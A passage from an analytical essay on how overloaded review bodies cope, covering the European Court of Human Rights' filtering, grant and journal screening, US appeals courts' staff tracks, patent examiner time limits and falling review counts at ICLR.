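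The Court responded by sorting the cases that survive the first look. Since 2009 it has taken urgent and serious cases first instead of mostly following the order of arrival. In 2021 it began to pick out "impact" cases, which are ordinary cases that raise an important issue for a country or for the Convention. It had found about 650 of them when it announced the policy. It sent the remaining ordinary cases to committees of three judges instead of chambers of seven. It also began to judge its success by how it handles the most important cases instead of by the total number of cases, according to the announcement, which the Finnish bar association (Asianajajaliitto) reproduced in *EIT ottaa käyttöön uuden merkittävien ratkaisujen priorisointijärjestelmän* (2021).

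By the end of 2025 the European Court of Human Rights' backlog was down to 53,450 cases, the lowest for 20 years. Its *Statistics 2025* shows that cases before the chambers halved during the year, to 9,300, while 38,300 were waiting for a committee. Most of the output was still filtering, with single judges making around 27,500 of the year's 38,573 decisions.

### Rejection without reasons

Explaining a rejection takes time, so overloaded institutions tend to stop doing it. The Court had stopped sending explanatory letters by March 2003, when a British minister told Parliament that this was part of its effort to deal with a backlog of 35,000 (Hansard, 2003). It gave applicants very brief reasons in the first years of Protocol 14 but soon stopped doing that too, as Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog about the Court, recorded.

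In 2015 the member states asked the Court to resume giving reasons for its rejections. In June 2017, after clearing its backlog of inadmissible cases, the Court began sending a signed decision that often names the ground of rejection. It kept the right to issue "global rejections" of applications with many hopeless complaints, according to ECHR Blog's *New System for Single-Judge Decisions* (2017). President Guyomar defends the standard wording as a compromise, arguing that fuller reasons would take resources from cases that deserve a full hearing.

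Even brief reasons for a rejection can reveal a mistake. Pia Deleuran, a Danish lawyer, sued over a television report that aired accusations against her and lost. She then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Denmark had failed to protect her reputation, a claim under Article 8 of the Convention, on private life. A specialist in media law had written twelve pages in support. In January 2022 a single judge rejected the application in five sentences, one of which said the application concerned Article 10, on freedom of expression. Brems, who published the decision, allows that this may have been a drafting slip, but it may also mean that nobody had read the case properly. The judge and the Court's leadership never answered Deleuran's letter about it. Under the older practice of giving no reasons, she would not have known about the mistake.

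In a comment on Brems's article, Piers Gardner notes that the Court can reopen a manifestly mistaken rejection, but says few people know this. An applicant also needs some reasons for the rejection before they can point to a mistake.

Other bodies have occasionally reviewed the same complaints afterwards. Loveland (2020), in *European Court of Human Rights single-judge decisions (still) deny justice*, describes the case of Sonia Yaker, whom a French court convicted for wearing a niqab in public. A single judge rejected her application, but the UN Human Rights Committee later found that France had violated her freedom of religion. This is limited evidence of a false rejection, because the Court's Grand Chamber upheld the same French law in another case in 2014. The two bodies disagreed about the law, so the single judge may have applied the Court's standard correctly. Loveland also cites two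 Dutch cases in which the UN Committee against Torture heard complaints that single judges had rejected and found no violation.

A few cases that critics selected cannot show how often single judges are wrong. The Court could estimate this by fully reviewing a random sample of rejections. If it checked 300 and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. At 2014 volumes, an error rate of 1% would still mean nearly 800 wrongful rejections a year. The 300 checks would also equal about half the full examinations the Court completed for ordinary cases that year, which helps explain why an overloaded institution might not try.

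### Grant agencies: skipping the discussion or the long proposal

The US National Institutes of Health screen applications later in the process. Usually three members of a panel read each application, write critiques and give preliminary scores before the panel meets. In the mid-1990s, as applications outgrew the time available at meetings, the agency began leaving those with weaker scores undiscussed. Panels now commonly discuss about half. Any member can ask to have an application discussed anyway, which guards against a single harsh score. Applicants whose work is not discussed still get the written critiques and can revise and reapply. They can appeal over a flaw in the process, such as a conflict of interest, but not over a difference of scientific opinion.

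This gives applicants far more than the Court's standard wording does, but it saves much less work. Suppose a panel of 25 would discuss 80 applications for 15 minutes each. The meeting would take 500 hours of their combined time, and skipping half the discussions would save 250. If each of the 240 critiques takes five hours, the panel also spends 1,200 hours on reading and writing. Skipping discussions doesn't reduce those hours, so the total falls by only about 15%.

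A two-stage competition rejects weaker applications earlier. In 2012 two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began asking for preliminary proposals of about four pages and inviting only the more promising applicants to write full ones, which saves work for both applicants and reviewers. The European Research Council, which funds research across the European Union, has traditionally asked for the whole proposal at the start, but its panels read only a short summary and the applicant's record in the first step. Outside referees see the full text only if the proposal passes this step, which saves the referees' time but not the applicants'.

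A short form can also attract more applicants. Suppose a full proposal takes 30 days to write and a preliminary one takes eight. If 1,000 teams compete and the agency invites 250 to write full proposals, the teams spend 15,500 days in total instead of 30,000. If about 2,800 teams compete and the agency still invites 250, the saving disappears, and the panel has nearly three times as many short proposals to read. The NSF divisions limited this risk by capping the number of preliminary proposals per investigator. By 2018 they had dropped the preliminary stage and begun accepting full proposals at any time of year, which removed the deadline rush.

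### Desk rejection at journals

At journals the first reader is an editor, who may look at little more than the abstract, the introduction and the main results. The author usually gets a short letter within days or weeks. Some editors consider appeals, but most authors try another journal, so a mistaken desk rejection does less harm than a mistaken rejection at the Court.

Desk rejection gradually became common in sociology as editors tried to keep submission open to everyone without exhausting themselves or their referees. Until the 1990s, the American Sociological Association's journals typically sought two reports on a paper. They now commonly get three or four, so each desk rejection saves referees up to twice as much work as it once did.

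Referees pushed in the same direction. *Revolt of the reviewers* (Oliver, 2016) describes how complaints about endless rounds of revision spread through sociology blogs. All the candidates to edit the *American Sociological Review* then promised fewer rounds, and Oliver saw much more rapid rejection at most of the field's journals than a few years earlier. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the later ScholarOne figures, in which desk rejections grew faster than total decisions.

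Journals may reject too few papers before review. An editor has to take time to justify rejecting a doubtful paper, but sending it out mostly uses the time of referees, whom every other journal also needs. The extra work caused by an editor's caution therefore falls largely on the rest of the field.

Esarey (2017) simulated several systems of peer review and found that in all of them the average reader would judge most accepted papers to be below the journal's standard. Chance also strongly influenced which papers were accepted. An active editor reduced some of these problems, but that editor both desk-rejected papers and overruled referees' votes, so the benefit may not come from desk rejection alone.

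False rejections are easier to study at journals than in courts, because rejected papers often appear elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. Papers that editors rejected without sending them to referees later received fewer citations on average than those rejected after review. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers in the whole set, 12 of them without sending them to referees.

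So the editors' quick judgments were informative on average but missed the most influential work. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and some authors probably improved their papers after the rejection. But papers in famous journals tend to attract extra citations, so the rejected papers did well despite a disadvantage. An unusual paper may be especially hard to judge quickly, because the editor has fewer similar papers to compare it with.

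### When weakness is cheap to see

A first look works best on faults that a reader can find without a full review. A registry lawyer can see within a minute that a court decision is missing, and an editor can see as quickly that a paper on bridge design does not belong in a sociology journal. An error in a statistical analysis takes much longer to find, and so does a flaw in a legal argument that shows only on close reading. The ground "manifestly ill-founded" covers both obvious and subtle failures, and applicants have most reason to worry when it is used for the subtle ones.

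The fewer other options a submitter has, the stronger an institution's grounds should be for rejecting an item without full review. A journal can reject on a fairly weak suspicion if the author can submit to another journal the next week. A court of last resort needs stronger grounds, or a working way to correct its mistakes.

Signs of weakness that are quick to spot can also disappear, for example when every submission is complete and fluently written. Suppose the first reader in the opening example now recognizes only 10% of the unsound items instead of 60%, and still wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. Then 910 of the 1,000 submissions go on to full review. Counting the time spent on first looks, the institution saves only 4% of its work, and it still loses nine sound items that reviewers would have accepted.

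## Adding reviewers and handing work to staff

If a quick first look leaves too many items for full review, an institution needs more reviewers. It can appoint more of the experts it already relies on, or give part of their work to staff with less experience and authority. The US federal courts of appeals gained some judges but came to rely far more on staff, and judges and scholars have argued about the results for half a century.

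### Why new reviewers arrive late

New reviewers need training from experienced reviewers, who are already in short supply. Suppose an office has 100 examiners who each decide 100 applications a year, and it hires 20 more. In the first year, each newcomer decides 30 applications and takes up a quarter of an experienced examiner's time. The office gains 600 decisions and loses 500, so its output rises by 1%. If the newcomers are fully trained after two years, the office can then decide 20% more applications than before. But if applications grow by 10% a year, they will have risen by 21% by then.

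An institution can avoid this delay by borrowing people who are already trained. In 1969 the Royal Society turned to referees outside its fellowship, which let it consult many more specialists without electing them as fellows. But other journals ask the same scientists to review, so borrowing helps much less when submissions are rising everywhere. ACL Rolling Review, for example, recruited more reviewers in early 2026, but its submissions grew much faster.

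Courts cannot decide how many judges they have. The regional courts of appeals, which review the decisions of federal trial courts and some agencies, received 12,788 appeals in 1971 and 65,418 in 2005, 5.1 times as many. Over the same period, Congress increased the number of judgeships from 97 to 167, or 1.7 times. (The often-quoted total of 179 includes 12 seats on a specialized court whose cases are not in these figures.) The load per judgeship therefore tripled, from 132 appeals a year to 392. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure for 2005. To keep the load at its 1971 level, Congress would have needed to create nearly 400 more judgeships, for a total of almost 500.

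Many judges did not want so many colleagues. *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource*, by the law professor Marin Levy (2013), recounts that Justice Felix Frankfurter warned in 1954 that steady growth would lower the quality of the judiciary, and that several appeals judges have since said the same. When Levy wrote, Congress had not created an appellate judgeship since 1990. A larger court also has more trouble staying consistent. Appeals judges sit in panels of three, so a court of 10 judges can form 120 different panels and a court of 20 can form 1,140.

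### One court, two tracks

Until about 1970, someone who appealed could usually expect three judges to read the briefs (the written arguments), hear the lawyers, discuss the case and publish a reasoned opinion. The courts gradually gave this up. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, told judges to publish only opinions of general value as precedent. In 1968 one court of appeals began deciding some cases without oral argument. From 1973 the courts hired staff attorneys, who work for the whole court, whereas a law clerk works for one judge. The number of staff attorneys grew from 117 in 1980 to 392 in 2004.

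For *The Mechanics of Federal Appeals* (2011), Levy interviewed judges and staff in five of the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits. Her account describes how the Fourth Circuit, which covers five states from Maryland to South Carolina, handled appeals at the time.

Suppose a company loses a contract case that raises a new legal question, and its lawyers appeal:

1. A mediator tries to settle the dispute, which succeeds in about a third of cases.
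2. If it fails, a lawyer in the clerk's office sees that the case needs oral argument. The office schedules it and rates its difficulty, so that panels get similar workloads.
3. Three judges study the briefs with their own law clerks and question the lawyers in court.
4. The judges confer, and one of them writes an opinion on which the others comment.
5. The court publishes the opinion, which binds trial courts and later panels in the circuit.

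A prisoner without a lawyer appeals after a trial judge dismisses his complaint about medical care:

1. The court offers no mediation, because he has no lawyer.
2. The clerk's office marks the case for decision without argument, as it does by rule for people who represent themselves.
3. A staff attorney reads the file. If she thinks the case deserves argument, she has to write to a panel and ask it to appoint a lawyer. Otherwise she drafts a decision and usually a memo explaining it.
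4. Three judges read the papers separately and vote without meeting. Any one of them can insist on argument.
5. The court issues a short unpublished decision.

The Fourth Circuit's staff attorneys wrote no memo for the cases they considered most straightforward, about 40% of those decided without oral argument. They sent the judges a draft decision and the file, then presented the cases in a telephone conference. These conferences took place twice a month, and the judges disposed of 45 to 75 appeals in each. A three-hour conference would allow two to four minutes of discussion per appeal, on top of any time the judges had spent on the papers beforehand.

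The court decided about 3,800 appeals a year on their merits and heard argument in about 450. That left about 3,350 cases for its 32 front-line staff attorneys, or about two a week each. But three judges had to vote on every draft. If the 13 active judges had shared the drafts equally, each would have voted on more than 770 a year, or more than three every working day, in addition to the argued cases. Semi-retired and visiting judges took some of that load.

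The other circuits in the study divided the work differently. The table's second column shows the number of appeals filed in the year to September 2010. The third shows the share of merits decisions that were in cases the court did not initially schedule for argument. Staff attorneys normally prepared these cases.

| Circuit | Appeals per active judge | Cases not scheduled for argument | How judges decided them |
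|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. | 131 | 20–30% | Mostly in a meeting with the staff attorney present |
| First | 255 | 71% | Each judge votes in turn |
| Second | 537 | 45% | Each judge votes in turn |
| Third | 282 | 17–27% | Judges vote separately, in no set order |
| Fourth | 373 | 88% | By separate votes or in a telephone conference |

Workload alone does not explain these differences. The Second Circuit had the most appeals per judge but gave staff attorneys about half the share of its cases that the Fourth did. Until the early 2000s, it heard oral argument in nearly every case except those of prisoners representing themselves.

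The Second Circuit moved most asylum appeals to a track without oral argument, where staff attorneys drafted the decisions, because shorter reviews at another institution had sent it many more cases. In 2002 the Department of Justice tried to clear a backlog of 56,000 cases at its Board of Immigration Appeals by letting single members decide cases in brief orders. The Board went from 31,797 decisions to 47,321 in a year, and many more of the people who lost went to court. Between September 2002 and September 2005, the number of agency cases waiting at the Second Circuit rose from 691 to 5,299.

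### Who gets an unpublished decision

An unpublished decision settles the case for the parties but does not bind later panels. Many unpublished decisions are available online despite the name, and lawyers have been able to cite them in every circuit since a rule change in 2006. Nearly 90% of the appeals courts' decisions on the merits are now unpublished, according to *Downright Indifference* (McAlister, 2020).

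The courts adopted unpublished decisions to cope with rising caseloads but kept using them as caseloads fell. They received about 44,500 appeals in the year to September 2021, a third fewer than in 2005, and 86.3% of that year's merits decisions were unpublished. McAlister compared the circuits over twenty years and found no correlation between their total caseload and their use of unpublished decisions. Once a court has hired staff and built routines around short decisions, it has little reason to go back when its caseload falls.

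Brown and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 appeals from 2008 to 2018 and found very large differences in who received a published opinion.

| Kind of appeal | Share with a published opinion |
|---|---|
| Environmental cases | 59% |
| Civil cases in which the US government was the original plaintiff | 37.9% |
| All civil appeals | 17.4% |
| Appeals from the Board of Immigration Appeals | 6.3% |
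| Prisoners' civil cases | 5% |
| Appeals by people without a lawyer | 2.1% |

Some of these appeals are requests for permission to appeal, which courts rarely answer with a published opinion. Excluding them raises the figure to 9.4% for prisoners and 2.8% for people without a lawyer. Brown and colleagues do not claim that having no lawyer causes a court to withhold publication. Many such appeals raise points that the courts settled long ago, so a court has little reason to publish another opinion on them.

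The reasons courts give also differ between appeals with and without lawyers. McAlister examined the 104 decisions the Fourth Circuit issued in the first week of October 2016. Two set a precedent and three followed oral argument. In 48 of the 69 appeals by people without a lawyer, the court gave no reasons of its own and either adopted the trial judge's reasons or said it had found no error. Among the 35 appeals by people with lawyers, it gave no reasons of its own in three.

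One week in one circuit is a small sample, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023) compared more than 11,000 decisions from all 12 regional circuits. People without a lawyer received decisions about half as long as those in other appeals, even when the outcome, publication status and use of oral argument were the same. Length is a crude measure of attention, since a weak appeal may need only a few lines. But when a court explains less, the losing party has a harder time spotting a mistake, as at the European Court of Human Rights.

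Unpublished decisions vary widely in length and substance. Brown and colleagues read a random sample of more than 1,400 from six circuits. Most unpublished decisions run to fewer than 1,000 words, and some consist of little more than "AFFIRMED". But the Fifth Circuit spent eleven pages on one claim for disability benefits, and the Fourth Circuit set out a new legal analysis in a 34-page unpublished opinion on a dispute over lawyers' fees. Judges may leave such opinions unpublished when they agree on a result but would rather not bind later panels to their reasoning.

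The initial screening largely determines how a court will handle an appeal on the staff track. In many circuits, a staff attorney drafts the decision in a case that will not be argued, and the panel then rarely considers publishing it. Brown and colleagues conclude that court employees therefore decide in effect which cases can become precedent, although the criteria for skipping argument differ from those for publication. In principle, a judge can reverse the screening choice at any point, but must first notice that something is wrong with a case labelled as routine.

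### Has the right to an appeal become optional?

The courts of appeals have to decide every proper appeal, while the Supreme Court has chosen most of its cases since 1925. William Richman and William Reynolds, two law professors, accuse appeals judges of quietly giving themselves the same freedom, without asking Congress for permission, by choosing which appeals would get serious attention and leaving the rest to staff. They also blame judges for resisting the obvious remedy of asking for many more colleagues. McAlister quotes their description of judges who "lavish attention" on some appeals and spend "a few minutes" on others.

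Defenders reply that the courts could not have kept up otherwise. In 2001 a panel of the Ninth Circuit wrote that few appeals courts, if any, had the resources to write a precedential opinion in every case. It was answering a panel of the Eighth Circuit, which had ruled a year earlier that judges exceed their constitutional power when they declare a decision non-precedential. The Eighth Circuit later withdrew that ruling because the government had paid the taxpayer who brought the case, which left nothing to decide.

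A rough calculation supports the defenders. In the 1970s Judge Ruggero Aldisert estimated that an appeals judge could read 240 sets of briefs a year. Since three judges hear each case, that amounts to 80 cases per judge. The regional courts decided 30,290 appeals on the merits in 2011, so full treatment would have required about 380 judges, but there were 167 judgeships. Semi-retired judges, who aren't counted here, do a good deal of work, but they could hardly have made up the difference.

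The same figures suggest that Richman and Reynolds were right about how many judges to add. They wanted to increase the number by as much as 100%. Levy (2014), reviewing their book in *Judging Justice on Appeal*, objects that they do not explain whether Congress should enlarge the existing circuits or create new ones, or how quickly. More than 150 new judges would also have cost over $150 million initially, and neither Congress nor the judiciary had shown any sign of wanting them.

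The comparison with the Supreme Court is partly unfair. When the Supreme Court declines a case, it does not rule on whether the lower court was right. On the staff track, three judges still vote on whether to uphold the decision, and any of them can call for argument. But the vote is a weak check if the judges do not look closely at what they are approving. Richard Posner, an appeals judge until 2017, thought judges must have a strong tendency to "sign on the dotted line" in such cases. With hundreds of drafts a year for each judge to approve, he was probably right in many cases.

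Levy accepts that judges' time is scarce and asks whether they spend it well. In her view, appeals courts exist to correct errors and develop the law, so they should give the most time to complex cases and new legal questions. They can give less to frivolous appeals, questions they see constantly, and cases that others have already reviewed properly, such as Social Security benefits claims, which pass through an administrative judge, an appeals council and a trial court before reaching an appeals court.

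She finds that the courts' practice mostly fits this scheme, except for the rule about people without lawyers, which sorts cases by who brought them. Those cases range from bankruptcy to job discrimination, and many are weak, but probably not all. McAlister cites an estimate by the legal scholar Ryan Copus that about 10% of civil appeals by people without lawyers are as likely to involve an error as other civil appeals.

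McAlister also questions whether the courts can judge the scheme by its results. If they rarely write full opinions in prisoners' cases, the law on prisoners' rights develops slowly. Later claims then look weaker because they have fewer precedents to rely on, which seems to justify giving them less attention.

Levy proposes an experiment to help test whether the sorting is right. A court would pick some staff-track cases at random, give them full treatment, and compare their rates of reversal and published opinions with those of ordinary argued cases. If the rates were as high, the sorting would be wrong. The judges would probably guess which cases were part of the experiment, and the extra arguments would take time. But a few hundred cases would provide better evidence than the courts have had in fifty years of using the system. In an earlier study, *The Mechanics of Federal Appeals*, Levy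 also urged the circuits to be more open about their practices and to share information with one another.

### The Supreme Court's shared memos

The Supreme Court receives about 6,000 petitions a year and accepts 60 or 70, according to Judicature's *Thirteen Fiefdoms*. Since 1972, most of the justices have pooled their law clerks to screen the petitions. Each petition goes to one clerk, who writes a memo for all the participating justices that summarizes the case and recommends whether to take it. The Court then hears the case if at least four of the nine justices vote to take it.

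Pooling saves a lot of reading. If seven justices with four clerks each share 6,000 petitions, each clerk writes about 214 memos a year. If each justice's clerks covered all the petitions separately, each clerk would write 1,500. But under pooling, a clerk who misses the point of a petition may mislead all seven justices, while separate reviews would give seven chances to notice it.

Clerks also have reason to be too cautious. All the justices see the mistake if a clerk recommends a case that turns out to be unsuitable, but probably nobody will notice if the clerk recommends against a good one. In a 2012 interview that Levy cites, Justice John Paul Stevens said clerks had told him they leaned against recommending a case when in doubt. With about 1% of petitions succeeding, that habit takes up little of the Court's time but may cause it to miss some important cases.

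### Conditions for delegation to work

Staff need experience to apply the standards that the judges would apply. In 2010 about half of the staff attorneys in the Third and Fourth Circuits had temporary terms, typically one or two years. Levy recommends longer terms and more specialization. People who see the same question every week learn to recognize unusual cases. The Second Circuit already had a team that handled only immigration appeals, and the main question in most of them was whether the immigration authorities had good grounds for disbelieving the applicant.

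Staff attorneys also have to be free to say that a case is unusual. A senior staff attorney told Levy that judges on his court had scolded staff for scheduling arguments the judges thought unnecessary, and that the staff had learned to avoid it. Levy suggests letting staff attorneys refer cases anonymously, or having a senior colleague approve each referral, so that no junior lawyer takes the blame.

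The judges have to check the drafts independently. Suppose each judge would overlook a wrong draft one time in five. If all three read it independently, they will all miss the error only once in 125 times, but if two of them follow whoever votes first, the panel will miss it one time in five. Judges who vote in turn can see earlier votes before casting their own, and the Third Circuit chose not to set a voting order partly to limit that influence. The D.C. Circuit's judges could question the person who wrote the draft, but each had about a third as many appeals as a judge on the Fourth Circuit.

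## Spending less time on each item, and what it does to accuracy

Judges who approve hundreds of staff drafts a year have little time for each one. Any overloaded institution can likewise save time by having its usual reviewers look at every item less closely. Doing so needs no new rule or budget, and outsiders may never notice.

It is hard to measure how much accuracy reviewers lose by spending less time on each item. When an institution gets busier, the mix of items it receives usually changes too, so its decisions may change for reasons unrelated to haste. The most useful evidence comes from cases where reviewers had less time but the items stayed much the same.

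### An unexpected load on two appeals courts

Reversal rates in the US appeals courts fell over the decades as caseloads rose, and some judges suspected that busy courts were letting more errors stand. The courts may also have been receiving weaker appeals, so the trend alone could not show whether those judges were right.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) offers a better test. After the Justice Department switched to shorter reviews in 2002, a wave of immigration cases raised caseloads by more than 40% in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The other circuits received far fewer of these cases.

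Huang studied civil appeals from the trial courts in those two circuits, including contract, injury and copyright disputes but not prisoners' cases. Immigration cases go straight from the agency to the appeals courts, so they could not have changed how trial judges handled civil suits. The most plausible way for them to affect civil appeals was by taking up the time of appeals court judges and staff.

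He compared the two flooded circuits, the Second and the Ninth, with nine others from late 1997 to September 2005, counting any decision that undid at least part of a trial court's ruling as a reversal. Between 1999 and 2001, the reversal rate averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, it had fallen by about four percentage points in both, while the rate in the other circuits stayed roughly level. For a court with a 10% reversal rate, a four-point fall means that 60 of every 1,000 appeals succeed instead of 100.

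The fall in reversals persisted when Huang left out appeals by people without lawyers, which mostly go through staff screening, and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were also busy with the immigration surge. Reversals also fell during an earlier crisis in the Second Circuit, when vacancies grew to five of the 13 judgeships between 1996 and 1998. They recovered quickly after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics does not easily explain why reversals fell and then rose, because both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

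Huang could not tell what had changed inside the courts. Judges may have upheld more rulings because they expected reversals to require longer opinions. They may also have refused more often to consider arguments that a party had not raised at trial, which usually hurts the appealing side.

He also suggests that the extra deference may have been sensible. An appeals court is more likely to be right than a trial judge partly because it has more time to think. If it loses that time, it may make fewer mistakes by trusting the trial judge, so pressing it to reverse more often could add errors.

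### The dispute over the reversal rate

In 2016 the legal scholar Shay Lavie reanalysed the same episode and found that the reversal rate fell in the Second Circuit but not in the Ninth. Lavie estimated the fall at 1.3 percentage points, about a third of Huang's estimate. Lavie argued that the Ninth Circuit had coped by changing its procedures, while the Second had kept its tradition of oral argument and spent less time on the decisions themselves.

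The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog is sceptical of both analyses. Huang and Lavie used different statistical methods to estimate what would have happened without the surge. The blog notes that reversal rates vary greatly from year to year. In its figures, the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate jumped from under 3% to over 11% in 2005. Labelling may explain some of that jump. Circuits differ in whether they call the same result a reversal or a remand, which sends a case back to the trial court, so Huang combined the two. Even so, swings this large make it hard to be confident about a change of one or even four percentage points.

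In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017), Jon Newman, a senior judge on the Second Circuit, accepts Lavie's figure but denies that it shows worse decisions. He argues that a small change in the mix of cases could easily explain it. He adds that a reversal often takes less writing than an affirmance, because one good argument is enough to reverse, while a court that affirms has to answer all the loser's main arguments. He points out that Lavie identified no decision that should have gone the other way.

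Newman's count of the court's workload makes both studies harder to interpret. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66% between 2001 and 2005, but cases reaching panels of judges rose by only 16%, from 1,325 to 1,531. Many of the immigration cases were still waiting. If Huang's estimate is right, either a modest increase in the judges' work had a large effect, or the strain on the staff who prepared the cases mattered more.

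A recent replication did not resolve the disagreement. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reproduced Huang's estimates with Huang's own data, but not with opinions from CourtListener, a free legal database. Howell also tested the reverse case, in which state legislatures add judges to an appeals court. Across 24 state courts and more than 700,000 opinions, each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Howell attributes the inconclusive results to the database, whose share of unpublished decisions varies widely between courts, and to the small number of large expansions, since only four courts gained four or more judges at once.

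The evidence is strongest for the Second Circuit, where Huang and Lavie both found a fall in reversals and the vacancy crisis provides a second episode. It is much weaker for the Ninth Circuit. Neither scholar could show that the extra affirmances were mistakes.

### Patent examiners after a promotion

Examiners at the US patent office get less time for each application when they are promoted. The office sets the hours by technical field and pay grade, on the assumption that senior examiners work faster. Each promotion usually cuts the time by 10–15%, and an examiner at grade 14 gets about half as long as one at grade 7. The average across all grades and fields is 19 hours, which has to cover reading the application, searching earlier patents and publications, writing up any objections and dealing with the applicant's replies.

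In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study what happens when the same examiner has less time. They matched the records of 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012, to the careers of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among examiners in the same field, so a promoted examiner should not receive better applications than before.

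The table shows the hours allowed in a simple field (compound tools) and a complex one (artificial intelligence). The last two columns show how many percentage points an examiner's grant rate rose above its level at grade 7. The last column separates the effect of promotion from that of years in the job.

| Pay grade | Hours, simple field | Hours, complex field | Rise in grant rate | Rise, allowing for experience |
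|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with authority to sign some decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the examination time went with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averaged 68% across the whole sample. Promoted examiners also appeared to search less, since a smaller share of the earlier documents listed on their patents came from the examiner rather than the applicant. They raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take especially long to prepare, because the examiner often has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

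By law, a patent application counts as valid unless the examiner can state a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding one is supposed to grant the patent. Appeals court judges with too little time seem to leave the existing judgment in place. In both institutions, hurried reviewers probably err towards the outcome that requires no further justification.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners grant more patents because they are better at recognizing good inventions. They looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. The patents an examiner granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed at the other two offices than those granted before it. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applicants rejected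 by time-pressed examiners are no more likely to appeal, which also suggests that the extra errors are mostly wrongful grants.

Promotion changes other things besides time. From the second stage of grade 13, examiners can sign some decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which might also make them more lenient. But grant rates rose at the lower promotions too, where supervision did not change. They also tended to jump at a promotion and then fall the longer an examiner stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at grade 14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If examiners grew more lenient with age or higher pay, the rate should have kept rising.

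The estimates are less certain for the lowest grades. Most examiners there win promotion within a year, so Frakes and Wasserman had to rely on the few who stayed longer to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. They also assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. Their evidence is still stronger than that from the court studies, because they followed the same people through several cuts in their time and checked the examiners' decisions against those of better-resourced offices.

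### Fewer reviews for each conference paper

Conferences can reduce the work on each paper by asking for fewer reviews. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied the scores reviewers gave before authors replied at ICLR, the machine-learning conference. The number of reviewed papers grew more than eightfold from 2023 to 2027. In 2027, reviews per paper dropped from 3.9 to 3.1, and the conference replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one.

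Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Arbuzov and colleagues used a model to estimate how well selection would work. They defined quality as whatever a paper's reviewers agree on, and treated each score as quality plus a random error. From the real scores, they estimated how widely the errors vary compared with quality. They then simulated each year's conference, accepting the 32% of papers with the highest average score. The table's second-to-last column shows the share of papers accepted in the simulation that were not among the best 32%, and the last column shows how often the simulated conference rejected a paper from the best tenth.

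| ICLR year | Papers reviewed | Reviews per paper | Wrongly accepted (model) | Best tenth rejected (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.8 | 32.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.9 | 34.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.1 | 35.2% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.9 | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.1 | 41.5% | 25% |

The share of wrongly accepted papers rose by 5.4 percentage points in the last year, more than in the previous three years combined. To find out why, Arbuzov and colleagues changed one feature of the simulated 2026 conference at a time. They attribute 2.5 to 3.1 points to fewer reviews and 1.6 to 2.2 to the coarser scoring scale, depending on which they changed first. Noisier scores account for the remaining 0.7.

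The coarser scale lowers accuracy because it produces many ties. With three reviews on a four-level scale, a fifth of the simulated papers had an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff, for example from two 2s and a 3. The model breaks these ties at random.

Extra reviews improve selection, but with diminishing returns. If two separate panels scored the same papers without rounding, the correlation between their average scores would be

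correlation = n / (n + v),

where n is the number of reviews per paper and v is the variance of the reviewers' errors divided by the variance of quality. The estimate of v for 2027 is 4.21. Three reviews therefore give a correlation of 0.42, four give 0.49, and ten give 0.70. Going back to 3.9 reviews per paper in 2027 would have taken about 33,000 more reviews, or 50 years of one person's work at three hours each, on top of 188 years for the reviews the conference already had. In the model, this would cut the share of wrongly accepted papers by only 2.3 points.

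The rise in errors before 2027 probably has a different cause. From 2023 to 2025, reviewers disagreed slightly less about the same paper, whereas one might expect more disagreement if overwork had made them careless. Average scores for different papers moved closer together because clear recommendations to accept fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%. The new submissions may have been more alike, but hurried reviewers choosing safe, middling scores would produce the same pattern, so the ratings do not rule out haste.

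ICLR makes its real decisions after authors reply to the reviews and reviewers discuss them, and area chairs use more than the average score to choose papers. Reviewers' scores agree much better after the discussion, but they may not be more accurate. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the changes in scores without adding any new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more but the accepted list got worse. Real replies do contain new information, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much it helped. The 2027 figures are also from 6 November 2026, early in the discussion, and some reviews may have arrived later. The drop in accuracy is therefore a good estimate of how fewer reviews affect the first round, but it may overstate the errors in the final list.

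### How less accurate review attracts more submissions

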